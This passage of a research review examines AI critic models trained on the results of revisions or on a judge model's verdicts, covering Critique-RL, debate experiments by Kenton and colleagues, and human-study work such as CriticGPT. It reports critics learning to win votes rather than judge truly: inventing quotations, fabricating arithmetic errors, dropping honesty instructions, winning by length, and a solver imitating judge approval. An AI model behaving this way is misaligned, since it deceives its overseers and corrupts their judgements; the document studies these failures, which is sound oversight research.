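| Imitation only | 44.2 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 76.3 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| Retroformer | 44.5 | 65.1 | 70.5 | 77.6 | 51.2 | 58.4 |
| CTRL | 46.1 | 69.3 | 70.6 | 76.7 | 53.5 | 62.2 |
| Critique-RL | 48.6 | 82.8 | 75.9 | 87.4 | 56.7 | 69.9 |

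Critique-RL led on every measure, and its lead was larger on verdicts than on answers. Results were similar with the 7B model, where 85.2 per cent of Critique-RL's verdicts on MATH were correct, compared with 71.4 per cent for CTRL and 67.6 per cent for imitation alone.

The test results for the two outcome-trained critics are better than the training curves suggest. Across both model sizes and all three test sets, their overall verdict accuracy was between 3.5 points lower and 4 points higher than the imitation critic's, and CTRL's was never lower. On these tests, rewarding the critic for revisions mostly failed to improve its verdicts, but it did not make them much worse.

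But the Retroformer critic's verdicts were poor to begin with. The 3B solver got 63.1 per cent of the MATH problems wrong at its first attempt, so a critic that called every answer wrong would have been right 63.1 per cent of the time. The Retroformer critic was right 65.1 per cent of the time, yet it raised the solver's score by more than seven points.

Xi and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. In the most informative test here, they began with the Stage I critic and ran Stage II without r_dis or the KL term, so r_refine was the only reward. On MATH, correct answers rose from 45.9 to 47.3 per cent while correct verdicts fell from 78.7 to 77.7 per cent. On AQuA, correct verdicts fell from 68.2 to 61.6 per cent and correct answers fell from 54.7 to 53.5 per cent. The fall in verdicts on MATH is small, and the change in AQuA answers amounts to about three questions. Still,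 the critic had already learned to judge answers, and it lost some of that ability when training rewarded only its effect on them.

Leaving out Stage I reduced performance less. A critic trained on the combined reward from the start reached 47.6 per cent right answers and 79.7 per cent correct verdicts on MATH, compared with 48.6 and 82.8 per cent for the full method. Once the verdict had its own reward, the choice of formula mattered much less. Replacing r_refine in Stage II with r_delta or r_correction made little difference on MATH, and verdict accuracy stayed at 82 per cent or above.

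A critic can also become much better at judging answers while improving them only slightly. Over the 500 steps of Stage I on MATH, verdict accuracy rose from 66.5% to 78.7%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 44.2% to 45.9%. Xi and colleagues give an example where the Stage I critic correctly detects an error, then gives advice that leads the solver to another wrong answer. Stage II raised the share of correct answers by another 2.7 points and verdict accuracy by another 4.

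Judging answers and giving useful advice are related skills, though. In one test, an outside check identified the wrong answers, so only the critic's advice mattered. All the critics did better, but Critique-RL still did best. Xi and colleagues take this as a sign that learning to judge also improves the advice. That seems plausible, since an error is easier to explain once the critic has correctly identified it.

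### Better answers with worse verdicts

Two results in the appendices of Xi and colleagues address whether a critic can improve answers while misjudging them more directly than the main table does. In the first, which uses Llama 3.2-3B, another small model from 2024, on GSM8K, both outcome-trained critics improved the solver's answers more than the imitation critic did but judged them less accurately. With the imitation critic, the solver got 50.8 per cent of answers right, and 68.1 per cent of the critic's verdicts were correct. The corresponding figures were 52.1 and 63.9 per cent for the Retroformer critic, and 52.2 and 66.0 per cent for the CTRL critic.

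The second example is more extreme. Xi and colleagues paired their critics with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model from 2025, and tested them on TheoremQA, a set of problems from fields such as physics and finance that the critics had not trained on. The model got 21.6 per cent of the problems right alone and 29.0 per cent right after reading critiques from the CTRL critic. Yet only 21.3 per cent of that critic's verdicts were correct. It would have scored 21.6 per cent by approving every answer and 78.4 per cent by rejecting every answer.

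Anyone relying on those verdicts would have accepted many wrong answers, even as the solver was improving. The critic must have missed at least 72 per cent of the errors, because its verdict accuracy would otherwise have been higher. Accurate verdicts can therefore hardly explain the improvement. It may have come from useful remarks in otherwise favourable critiques, or the solver may have benefited from another attempt. Xi and colleagues report no run in which this solver revised its TheoremQA answers without a critique, so both explanations remain open.

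On the same problems, Critique-RL more than doubled the share of correct verdicts, to 51.1 per cent, but raised the share of right answers by only 1.4 points, to 30.4 per cent. When the solver was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the CTRL critic's verdicts were just as bad and the solver gained almost nothing. How much a poor verdict harms the revised answer depends on the solver, but a person who believes the verdict is harmed equally whichever solver is used.

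Half of the improved verdicts on TheoremQA were still wrong, although 93.0 per cent of the same method's verdicts were correct on familiar kinds of mathematics problems. Training the verdict directly helps, but it does not guarantee good judgement on new material, where an overseer would most need it.

Xi and colleagues also tested the quality of the critiques. They collected 600 that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and asked GPT-4o to rate them, giving it the correct answers and solutions. GPT-4o found correct verdicts in 96.2 per cent and rated 93.3 per cent as high quality. This is good evidence that most of this critic's successful critiques succeed for sound reasons, though about 40 of the 600 worked without being rated as high quality.

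But the sample contains only wrong answers that were then corrected, so it excludes false alarms about right answers and critiques that misled the solver into another error. The ratings also cover only the critic trained with a reward for verdicts. Answering this section's question would require the same ratings for a critic trained on r_refine alone, with failures included, and the paper does not report them.

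A version of the method was also tried on news summaries, a task without an answer key. A reward model, a model trained to score text, gave each summary a mark from 1 to 10. The closer the critic's own mark was to the reward model's, the more reward the critic received for its verdict. The critic's average error fell from 2.77 points to 0.98. Accuracy here means agreement with the reward model, so if that model overrates fluent summaries that contain mistakes, the critic learns to overrate them too.

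### When the reward does teach accuracy

The programming critic of Xie and colleagues provides evidence on the other side, since its final training stage, reinforcement learning, used only the results of revised programs. They measured its verdicts with F1 scores, which combine how often a given verdict is correct with the share of programs deserving that verdict that receive it. The average score across passing and failing programs was 61.2 before training, 68.6 after imitation and 69.1 after reinforcement learning.

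Nearly all the improvement came from imitating critiques that had been written with access to the test results. Reinforcement learning added half a point. It raised the score for one group of programs by 3.8 points and lowered it for the other by 2.4, similar to the opposite changes that Xi and colleagues saw. But it did not undo what the critic had already learned about judging.

It is hard to say whether the improvement was on passing or failing programs. According to the paper's labels, the critic scored 93 on passing programs and 45 on failing ones. Fewer than 8 per cent of the solver's first attempts passed, and both scores can't be right with that mix, because a critic that scored 93 on so few passing programs would score about 99 on the failing ones. Either the labels are swapped or the team tested the critic's verdicts on a different mix of programs. The average of the two scores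 is the same either way.

If the labels are reversed, reinforcement learning made the critic better at recognising working programs, which would fit the fall in how many of them the solver spoiled. After imitation, the critic's feedback caused the solver to spoil 3.03 per cent of all its programs. Only 7.88 per cent worked to begin with, so the solver was spoiling well over a third of its working programs. After reinforcement learning the figure fell to 0.85 per cent of all programs, or about one in nine of the working ones. This solver tended to act on bad criticism, so false alarms did a lot of damage, and the reward trained the critic to cause less of it, as the condition above predicts for a large s.

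The critic also did moderately well outside programming. On JudgeBench, where it had to choose the better of two GPT-4o answers in several subjects, it was correct 64.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Xie and colleagues describe this as competitive with stronger models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The critic's verdicts are informative, but not accurate enough to rely on alone.

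One of the sample critiques they print gives a false reason for a correct verdict. The task is to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k 0s or at most k 1s. The solver's program counts the substrings that meet each condition and adds the two totals, so it double-counts substrings that meet both. The critic correctly calls the program wrong and mentions a problem with overlap, but it also falsely claims that the program doesn't consider every possible substring. It advises going through all the substrings one by one and checking whether either condition holds.

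A solver that follows this advice will no longer count anything twice, so the critic isn't penalized for the false claim. An engineer who reads the same critique may spend time looking for missing substrings. This is one sample, so we can't tell from it how often such claims occur or whether training made them more common.

For 200 answers, Yu and colleagues asked three doctoral students to compare the critiques that LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, wrote before and after it was trained for critique utility. The students preferred the trained critic's text in 48 per cent of cases and the original's in 17 per cent; the rest were ties. They also preferred the trained critic to the much larger LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, by 66 per cent to 15.5. Its lead was narrower, 38 per cent to 29.5, over a critic that had learned from a model's preferences between critiques.

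The students also gave the main reason for each preference, converted here from percentages to numbers of critiques. Against the original model, the trained critic had 18 wins and 10 losses for accuracy, and 40 wins and 4 losses for constructive advice. Against the 70B model, it had 20 wins and 13 losses for accuracy, and 36 wins and 6 losses for constructive advice. The students therefore found the trained critic more accurate more often than they found it less accurate, but it differed most from the original in giving advice that a solver could use.

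Any two students agreed on only 58.5 to 63 per cent of the critiques when rating each as a win, a tie or a loss. Students could also prefer a critique that was wrong. In one published example, they preferred the trained critic's advice, mainly for its clarity. The task was to find how many places a sorted list had been rotated. The critic said to find the index where the order breaks and subtract it from the length of the list, which gives 7 instead of 3 on the problem's first test. The revised program followed this advice and failed that test.

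The critiques that readers preferred did not reliably lead to better revisions either. Of the three rivals, the critic trained on preferences between critiques came closest to the winner when the students compared critiques, but its critiques led to revisions no better than those from the other two. A reader's opinion of a critique, the critique's effect on the solver, and the accuracy of its verdict are three separate measurements.

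Yu and colleagues tested their critics on RewardBench, which measures whether a model can pick the better of two answers. All five critics trained on the results of revisions improved, with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct rising from 69.7 to 77.6 per cent. Training on preferences between critiques lowered the same model's score to 65.6. This is some of the best evidence that a reward based on revisions can teach judgement. However, the reward came from another model's comparisons of answers, so the critic may have picked up that model's preferences. Choosing between two answers is also easier in one respect than judging a single answer, because the critic doesn't have to decide whether both are wrong.

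### A critique that fits any answer

Some researchers see it as an advantage that a critic can help without judging well. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a weak model may be unable to solve a hard problem or judge an answer to it, but can still suggest a direction for revision, such as adding a missing condition or checking a boundary case. The stronger model can then work out the details, provided the suggestion isn't misleading.

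In one test, Phi-4-mini-instruct criticised answers from Phi-4, a model nearly four times its size. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the share of answers right at the first attempt rose from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it rose only from 50.5 to 52.0 per cent. In a similar test with two reasoning models on 60 problems from a mathematics competition, the share rose from 71.7 to 75.0 per cent, a gain of two problems. The critic on its own solved only 40 per cent of the problems.

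These experiments compared the score of the solver's first answer with that of a second answer it wrote after reading the critique. They did not test revision without feedback, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt, particularly on IFEval, where a model can often find an instruction it failed to follow by rereading its answer.

To test whether the content of a critique matters, Jin and colleagues generated up to 16 answers to each question, with a critique and a revision for each. They then gave the solver a single critique with all the answers to that question. In one version, they chose a critique that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, if there was one. In another, they chose a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The scores below are the percentages of questions for which at least one attempt was right.

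| Feedback | GPQA, 4 attempts | GPQA, 16 attempts | IFEval, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| A separate critique for each answer | 77.3 | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| One previously helpful critique | 80.3 | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| One random critique | 72.2 | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| One previously harmful critique | 68.2 | 83.3 | 88.0 |

With four attempts on GPQA, the solver did 6.6 points worse with the harmful critiques than with no feedback, but with 16 attempts it did only half a point worse. On IFEval, it did about 10 points better with the harmful critiques than with no feedback. So a reward based on revisions would have penalized misleading text on GPQA's science questions, but hardly at all on IFEval's instructions.

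In the row for helpful critiques, the solver did slightly better with one critique for all its answers than with a separate critique for each, even though the single critique had been written about only one of them. Jin and colleagues conclude that good critiques can contain guidance that applies to many answers, such as a common mistake or a more reliable method. The selection used the answer key, which gave it an unfair advantage, but a critique can evidently still improve an answer it does not describe. A person who read that critique as an assessment of the answer could be badly misled, because the answer might not contain the error it describes.

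Jin and colleagues saw a related danger when they used critiques to train the stronger model. A revised answer could be correct even if the critique was vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement. They therefore kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and a separate check found the critique relevant and useful as guidance. They don't report what happens without this check, so its benefit is unknown. The check also doesn't test whether the critique's verdict on the original answer was accurate.

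## What do critics learn when a model judge's verdict is the reward?

Many of the tasks that motivate scalable oversight have no answer key, so a developer may have to use a judge model's verdict as the reward. A critic can then be trained with an agreement reward, which it earns by convincing the judge, whether or not its criticism is true. If training on a reader's response teaches critics to persuade, the effect should appear under this reward. The August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues used this reward and describes both what the critic came to write and how much the solver improved.

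### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

They trained a 2025 model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school pupils. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. The judge solved 66.7 per cent of the validation problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

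A single model played both solver and critic, with different instructions for each role and roughly half of the training spent on each. In both roles the model could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only the finished solution and critique. The solver and critic split the judge's eight votes, as described earlier, and the answer key did not affect their rewards. Kenton and colleagues used it only to measure how often the solver was right and how well the judge could tell whether it was.

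For the judge they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number of right ones it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FP is the number of wrong ones it accepts. The result is 1 if every verdict is correct and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to whether the solutions are right.

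Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts 56 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones is 80 per cent accurate and has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.57. A judge that accepts 68 right ones and 24 wrong ones is 74 per cent accurate, but its MCC is only 0.29 because it accepts nearly every solution. Kenton and colleagues treated a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

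### Training with and without a critic

When the judge read solutions without a critique, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to write in an authoritative tone, take unjustified shortcuts and declare some problems flawed. It also wrote passages that imitated the judge or a critic approving its work. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such passages 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The imitated approval can accompany a wrong answer as easily as a right one, so it is persuasion in the sense defined earlier, although it came from the solver and no critic was involved.

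With a critic, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 per cent instead of declining. The peak was 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the answer key replaced the judge. The critic therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key.

The gain of two percentage points is small and comes from few runs: three without a critic, one with the answer key and four with a critic, which differed in their word limits or instructions. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that the critic raised the peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when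 accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Kenton and colleagues also trained the solver on a fifth of the data. With the answer key as the reward, the solver did well on the problems it had practised but worse on new ones. With the judge as the reward, this gap was much smaller, so tricks that worked on the judge in training also worked on new problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific to the question. If so, a phrase that persuades the judge on one question will probably work on others, which makes persuasion easier to learn than mathematics in this respect.

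### What the critic learned to write

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by late training it rarely did. Its default instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and they included a warning that misleading the judge would be a direct failure of its role. In other runs, the critic was instructed to present the strongest possible evidence against the solution, but it ended up behaving the same way under both sets of instructions.

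This happens because the reward favors objecting, even when objections usually fail. A critic that concedes can expect almost no votes, while an objection that wins one vote in eight receives a reward of 0.125. The instruction to be honest had no effect on the reward.

By this stage the solver was right about three quarters of the time, so a critic that hardly ever concedes must argue against correct answers in most of its critiques. A person could therefore learn very little from the fact that this critic had objected. Three quarters of its statements were not necessarily false, though, since a critique can point to a weak step without calling it an error.

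The objections were mostly of two types. Some identified steps the solver really had skipped or claims it had not justified, and the judge accepted these. Others were about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These sometimes got a few votes but seldom a majority.

The complaints about skipped steps resemble the prosecutor's strategy described earlier, because the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right. An incomplete argument can still lead to a right answer.

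Two of the transcripts Kenton and colleagues published show how much depended on the judge's ability to check the critic's objections. In one, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. It assumed that a certain sum could be as low as about 3.62. The critic objected that no numbers satisfying the problem's conditions would produce that sum. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed with the critic and rejected the solution. In the other, the solver correctly found the two values of x that put three logarithms in a geometric sequence, but the critic claimed that the solver had contradicted itself in handling a special case. The judge checked both values, found them correct and accepted the solution.

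The critic sounded equally sure in both cases, but its claim influenced the judge only in the first, because the judge did the mathematics. The transcripts were chosen as illustrations, though, and Kenton and colleagues do not report how often the critic's objections were true.

### A judge that cannot check

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge to see what happens with less checking. They switched off its reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems by itself.

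The judge was easily swayed, and the critic now relied mainly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solver or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and it added bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Its valid criticisms were nearly all about copying mistakes.

The reward formula and the starting model were the same as before, so the change in the critic's behaviour most likely came from the judge. An invented quotation earns as much reward as a real one unless the judge compares it with the solution. This result is the clearest evidence so far that a reward based on a reader's verdict can teach a critic to write false text, and it suggests that the amount of false text depends on how much the reader checks.

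Despite the bluffing, the weakened judge's MCC held up better with a critic than without one, and the solver became more accurate. Letting the solver reply to the critique improved both results further. The solver trained by the weakened judge with a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as the one trained by the normal judge with a critique alone. With the normal judge, adding a rebuttal did not help. Like the critiques, the rebuttals used capitals and accusations. Kenton and colleagues call the improvement a tentative point in favour of longer debates, but say that the behaviour was not what they had hoped for.

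They then told the solver to hide a mistake that made its final answer wrong, and told the critic to mislead the judge by inventing a flaw in a right solution or defending a wrong one. The solver soon ignored its instructions and solved the problems properly, probably because that was the easier way to win. With the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors that the judge believed. The solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without these instructions, although the judge performed worse.

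So training removed an instruction to be honest but kept one to fabricate errors. Both outcomes make sense if the critic keeps whatever wins votes, because it loses votes when it is honest about a correct solution and wins them by fabricating errors when the judge doesn't check.

### Winning by length

All of these results depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues add that the solver's accuracy collapsed during these runs. One likely reason is that when the critic wins against every solution, the solver gets the same reward whether it is right or wrong, so it has nothing to learn from.

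The main experiments limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to the excess. This kept the critic and the solver in balance. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable. The limits applied only to the visible critique, so the critic could still reason privately at any length.

Kenton and colleagues, whose paper otherwise supports debate, conclude that with current models and protocols, debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. A word limit, for example, stops a critic from winning through length, but it doesn't make a true criticism earn more reward than a false one of the same length. The critic may still find other ways to win that are unrelated to truth.

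Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit may also lead the judge to accept a wrong solution. In their post, Kenton and colleagues worry that restricting the critic could keep important criticisms from the judge and let subtle flaws through. They attribute part of the imbalance between critic and solver to the critic going second, because it can tailor its criticism to a solution it has already read, while the solver has to prepare for any criticism.

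### Rewarding the critic for the truth

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in training. To find out whether the critic could do better, Kenton and colleagues ran two further experiments, this time using the answer key to reward it. In both, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the solutions, and they trained only the critic.

In B-judge, the critic assessed whether the solution was right and earned a reward for being correct. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on problems it had not trained on. In B-convince, the critic earned a reward when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend right solutions and attack wrong ones. Its reward increased slowly.

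The two rewards favour the same verdicts, but in B-convince the critic gets information about the truth only through the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to provide a clear signal, or that the judge may have changed its first assessment too rarely, but they did not test either explanation.

An invented example shows how large the effect of a judge that rarely follows the critic could be. Suppose the judge follows the critic's verdict 20 per cent of the time and otherwise reaches its own verdict, which is right 75 per cent of the time. The table shows the average reward for three critics.

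| Critic | B-judge | B-convince |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Always wrong | 0.0 | 0.6 |

A critic that is always correct earns 1 point more than one that is always wrong under B-judge, but only 0.2 points more under B-convince. A difference of 0.2 can easily be too small to detect when the reward is based on a few uncertain votes.

A stubborn judge should weaken an agreement reward in the same way, yet the critic in the main experiment learned its strategy in roughly the first quarter of training. Kenton and colleagues point to a difference in the task. The main experiment's critic always argues that the solution is wrong, so it can use the same approach every time. In B-convince, the critic must first work out which side is true and then persuade a judge that may have just read a confident but mistaken solution. An agreement reward may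 therefore be easier to learn from because the critic doesn't have to work out whether the solution is correct.

B-judge also bears on whether the critic in the main experiment recognised that the answers it attacked were right. The two critics started from closely related models, and the one in B-judge learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so a lack of ability doesn't obviously explain the debating critic's attacks. But B-judge taught this skill directly, so it doesn't prove that the debating critic had the same skill, or that it recognised a particular solution as right before attacking it. The debating critic's private reasoning might help settle the question, but Kenton and colleagues do not report an analysis of it.

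They did not examine the texts from B-judge or B-convince either. The results show how quickly the rewards rose, but not whether a critic rewarded for convincing a judge of the truth uses sound reasons. The critic could bluff the judge into a true verdict and still get full reward under B-convince.

### An opponent makes a difference

The main experiment measured success by the solver's accuracy, whereas earlier research on debate usually measured whether the judge made better decisions. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama 3 8B to argue about short stories that the judge could see only in quotations. In each debate, one copy of the model defended the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and another defended a tempting wrong one. Each debater received an agreement reward equal to the judge's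 final confidence in its side.

Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, which had the same kind of reward but no opponent and had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts, because the original sided with the consultant 72 per cent of the time, even though the consultant was right only half the time.

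The judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher after debate training, but it did not similarly improve when the consultants became more persuasive. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, describes debate as the only protocol tested in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

Debaters and consultants had similar incentives to persuade, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. A false claim is riskier for a debater because an opponent can expose it. Some of debate's benefit also came from the judge hearing both sides. When the judge read two consultants who argued for opposite answers but never saw each other's arguments, most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy disappeared. But the judge still didn't become more accurate as those consultants improved.

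In these debates, one debater always defended the correct answer and could respond to the other side, which gave the judge more protection against misleading arguments than a critic's reader usually has. When Kenton and colleagues' critic attacked a correct solution, the solver could reply only in the runs with a rebuttal. An engineer reading a critique of a program is in much the same position as the judge in the runs without a rebuttal, and has to test the objection alone.

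### Does the critic need training?

If the critic's main effect is to make the judge more careful, an untrained critic might work as well as a trained one. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 without training any models. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker judge scored every pair. The team then compared a randomly chosen critique with the most damaging of ten. Picking the top-scoring output from a set, called best-of-N selection, imitates some of the effects of training.

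The main results come from Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as both solver and critic on 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs. Selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest without a critique lowered accuracy on programming and proofs. Adding a critic countered this drop. But choosing the most damaging critiques, instead of using them unfiltered, made almost no difference to how often the selected solution was right.

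Arcadia Alignment does not consider this conclusive. The samples were too noisy to reveal a small benefit, and the questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter. The critics also had no private reasoning. They often raised several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them.

Preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues suggest the opposite. Using a fixed critic gave results no better than using no critic at all, and they concluded that training the critic alongside the solver is essential. The findings may be compatible, because a solver in a long training run has time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks, whereas best-of-N selection only chooses among existing solutions. A test on 28 questions doesn't show that critic training is unnecessary.

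Selection did help on some programming questions, where the better critiques found an input on which the program failed. In one published example, the program used a formula for the expected number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from the middle. A weaker critique tried several small cases and wrongly concluded that the formula matched them all, and the judge gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being correct. A stronger critique used a star with two arms of length one, on which the formula gives 6, and claimed that the right answer was 4, after which the judge's estimate fell to zero.

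Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail on that input. But the right answer is 5, not 4, because the walker needs one step to reach the first tip and an average of four more to reach the other. The critique therefore has a correct verdict and a useful test case, but also a false number. The judge could answer only yes or no, so it had no room to check that number. A person who did the sum would find both the program's error and the critique's.

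### How a misleading critic can train a better solver

Some of these critics misled the judge while the solver they were helping to train continued to improve. Another team saw this even more clearly in a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. It used a Qwen3 model as both solver and critic, a weaker judge, and mathematics problems that the solver could mostly solve already. The critic learned to condemn solutions harshly regardless of their merits. In a longer format, it first agreed with the solver, then argued against it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer respond. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy continued to rise. The team ran each protocol only once and advises against drawing firm conclusions.

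Arcadia Alignment gives the basis for an explanation. The solver can improve without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as the judge's verdicts are informative on average. The solver's improvement depends on how much more often the judge accepts right solutions than wrong ones. If the judge becomes harsher towards both, right solutions may still be accepted more often, and the gap can even grow.

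The table uses invented numbers and assumes that 75 per cent of a solver's solutions are right. It compares a judge that the solver has learned to get favourable verdicts from with the same judge after it reads a harsh critique of every solution.

| | No critic | Harsh critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 95% | 60% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 85% | 20% |
| Correct verdicts overall | 75% | 65% |
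| Judge's MCC | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Average extra reward for a right solution | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The critic lowers the judge's overall accuracy because it leads the judge to reject many correct solutions. But it leads the judge to reject incorrect solutions even more often, so the solver gains four times as much from being correct. This improvement shows up in the MCC but not in the accuracy figure.

If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so the reward can't train the solver to improve. That fits the collapse Kenton and colleagues saw without word limits. Even if right solutions earn much more than wrong ones, the solver may not improve, because it can also raise its reward by making wrong solutions look better.

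Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that misleads, within limits, because after training they keep only the solver's first response and discard the critic. In their post, they compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. They say the critic may lie and the protocol would still be working correctly, since only the solver's answer has to be right and well-intentioned. They were less comfortable with the critic's use of capital letters and its demands that the judge rule against the solver, which they describe as apparent judge hacking.

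A developer who wanted to keep the critic and show its critiques to people would have to evaluate it differently. In the invented example, the harsh critic leads the judge to reject 50 of every 100 solutions, and 30 of those 50 are correct. The solver can learn from these verdicts because training averages their effect over thousands of attempts. A person with one solution and one critique has only a single verdict, and this judge's rejections are wrong 60% of the time.

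## Do critiques help people judge correctly?

Researchers have measured whether critiques help people find more flaws in an answer, whether people rate the critiques highly, and whether people judge the answer correctly. A gain in one of these outcomes does not reliably predict a gain in the others. A reader who copies every complaint from a critique will list more flaws, some of them false, and may reject a sound answer. Readers can also prefer a critique that is wrong, as they did in the study by Yu and colleagues. Oversight depends on correct judgments, but the two best-known experiments with critics and human readers mostly measured the other two outcomes.

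### More flaws found in summaries

Saunders and colleagues (2022) gave paid labellers a text, a question about one aspect of it and a short summary that answered the question. The labellers had to list every flaw they could find in the summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques written by a model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. They could copy any of these critiques into their list with a click.

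Labellers with critiques listed about 50 per cent more flaws and took hardly any longer. Most of their entries started as the model's text, and they edited only 15.3 per cent of the critiques they used, so the result means little unless those critiques were valid. Saunders and colleagues checked this with summaries in which the writer had planted a flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found the planted flaw 27 per cent of the time on their own and 45 per cent with critiques. The summary writers judged 73 per cent of the criticisms from unassisted labellers to be valid, and 71 per cent of those from assisted labellers.

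This is good evidence that the critiques helped people find real flaws. But because the lists grew and the share of valid criticisms stayed about the same, the number of invalid criticisms grew too. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Assisted labellers were also harsher. They found a flaw in 78 per cent of the model's own summaries and rated the summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, while labellers working alone found a flaw in 54 per cent and gave an average rating of 5.6. The lower ratings may be more accurate, but the experiment had no independent measure of quality to compare them with. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

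Saunders and colleagues had first tried to measure correct judgements directly. A labeller chose the better of two answers, and they treated the majority view of five unassisted people as the correct choice. Critiques written by people made the labeller's choices significantly more accurate, while the model's critiques improved them only slightly, which could have been chance. They abandoned this design because it needed much more labelling to detect an effect, and turned to counting flaws, which they expected to be easier. The weak result for the model's critiques may therefore reflect a shortage of data, but this experiment was the project's only test of whether critiques helped people judge better.

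### Flaws a model can detect but not explain

A critic can pass on to a person only what it can put into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their models could recognise more flaws than they could explain. They had a model write two answers to the same question, then picked one by two methods. The first used the model's score for how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The second used a person's judgement of whether the model's critique of each answer was valid and how serious the flaw was. If the score picks better answers than the critiques do, the model has information about quality that its critiques leave out.

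The gap between the score and the critiques depended on the task. On summaries, the score picked better answers, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The score also did better on a logic puzzle in which the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, although there the gap may have narrowed with size. The critiques did better on addition problems and multiple-choice reading tests.

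In another test, the model was asked to tell an honest summary from a deliberately misleading one. Saunders and colleagues sampled several critiques of each summary and kept the one the model rated most helpful. This method's accuracy rose as they sampled more critiques, but levelled off below that of the direct score.

The gap on summaries is notable because a person had filtered out the invalid critiques, which gave the critiques an advantage in the comparison. The gap could have a harmless explanation if the score depends on clues such as the style of a labeller whose summaries often contain mistakes, since that style is no reason to reject a particular summary. Whatever the explanation, a critic may rate an answer as probably wrong without giving the overseer a convincing reason.

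### A critic trained on human ratings

McAleese and colleagues (2024) went further by training a critic on people's ratings of critiques. The critic, CriticGPT, belonged to the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and explained each one. They then compared and rated several critiques of each altered program. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

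CriticGPT is therefore an effect-trained critic whose reader is a person. But the raters had an unusual advantage because they had just inserted a real bug into the program themselves. A critique that missed the bug was unlikely to seem thorough to them. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without inserted bugs, the raters agreed with each other less and the critics performed much worse on automated tests. The raters' knowledge made the reward depend partly on accuracy, but only for the bugs they knew of. They still had to check every other claim in a critique.

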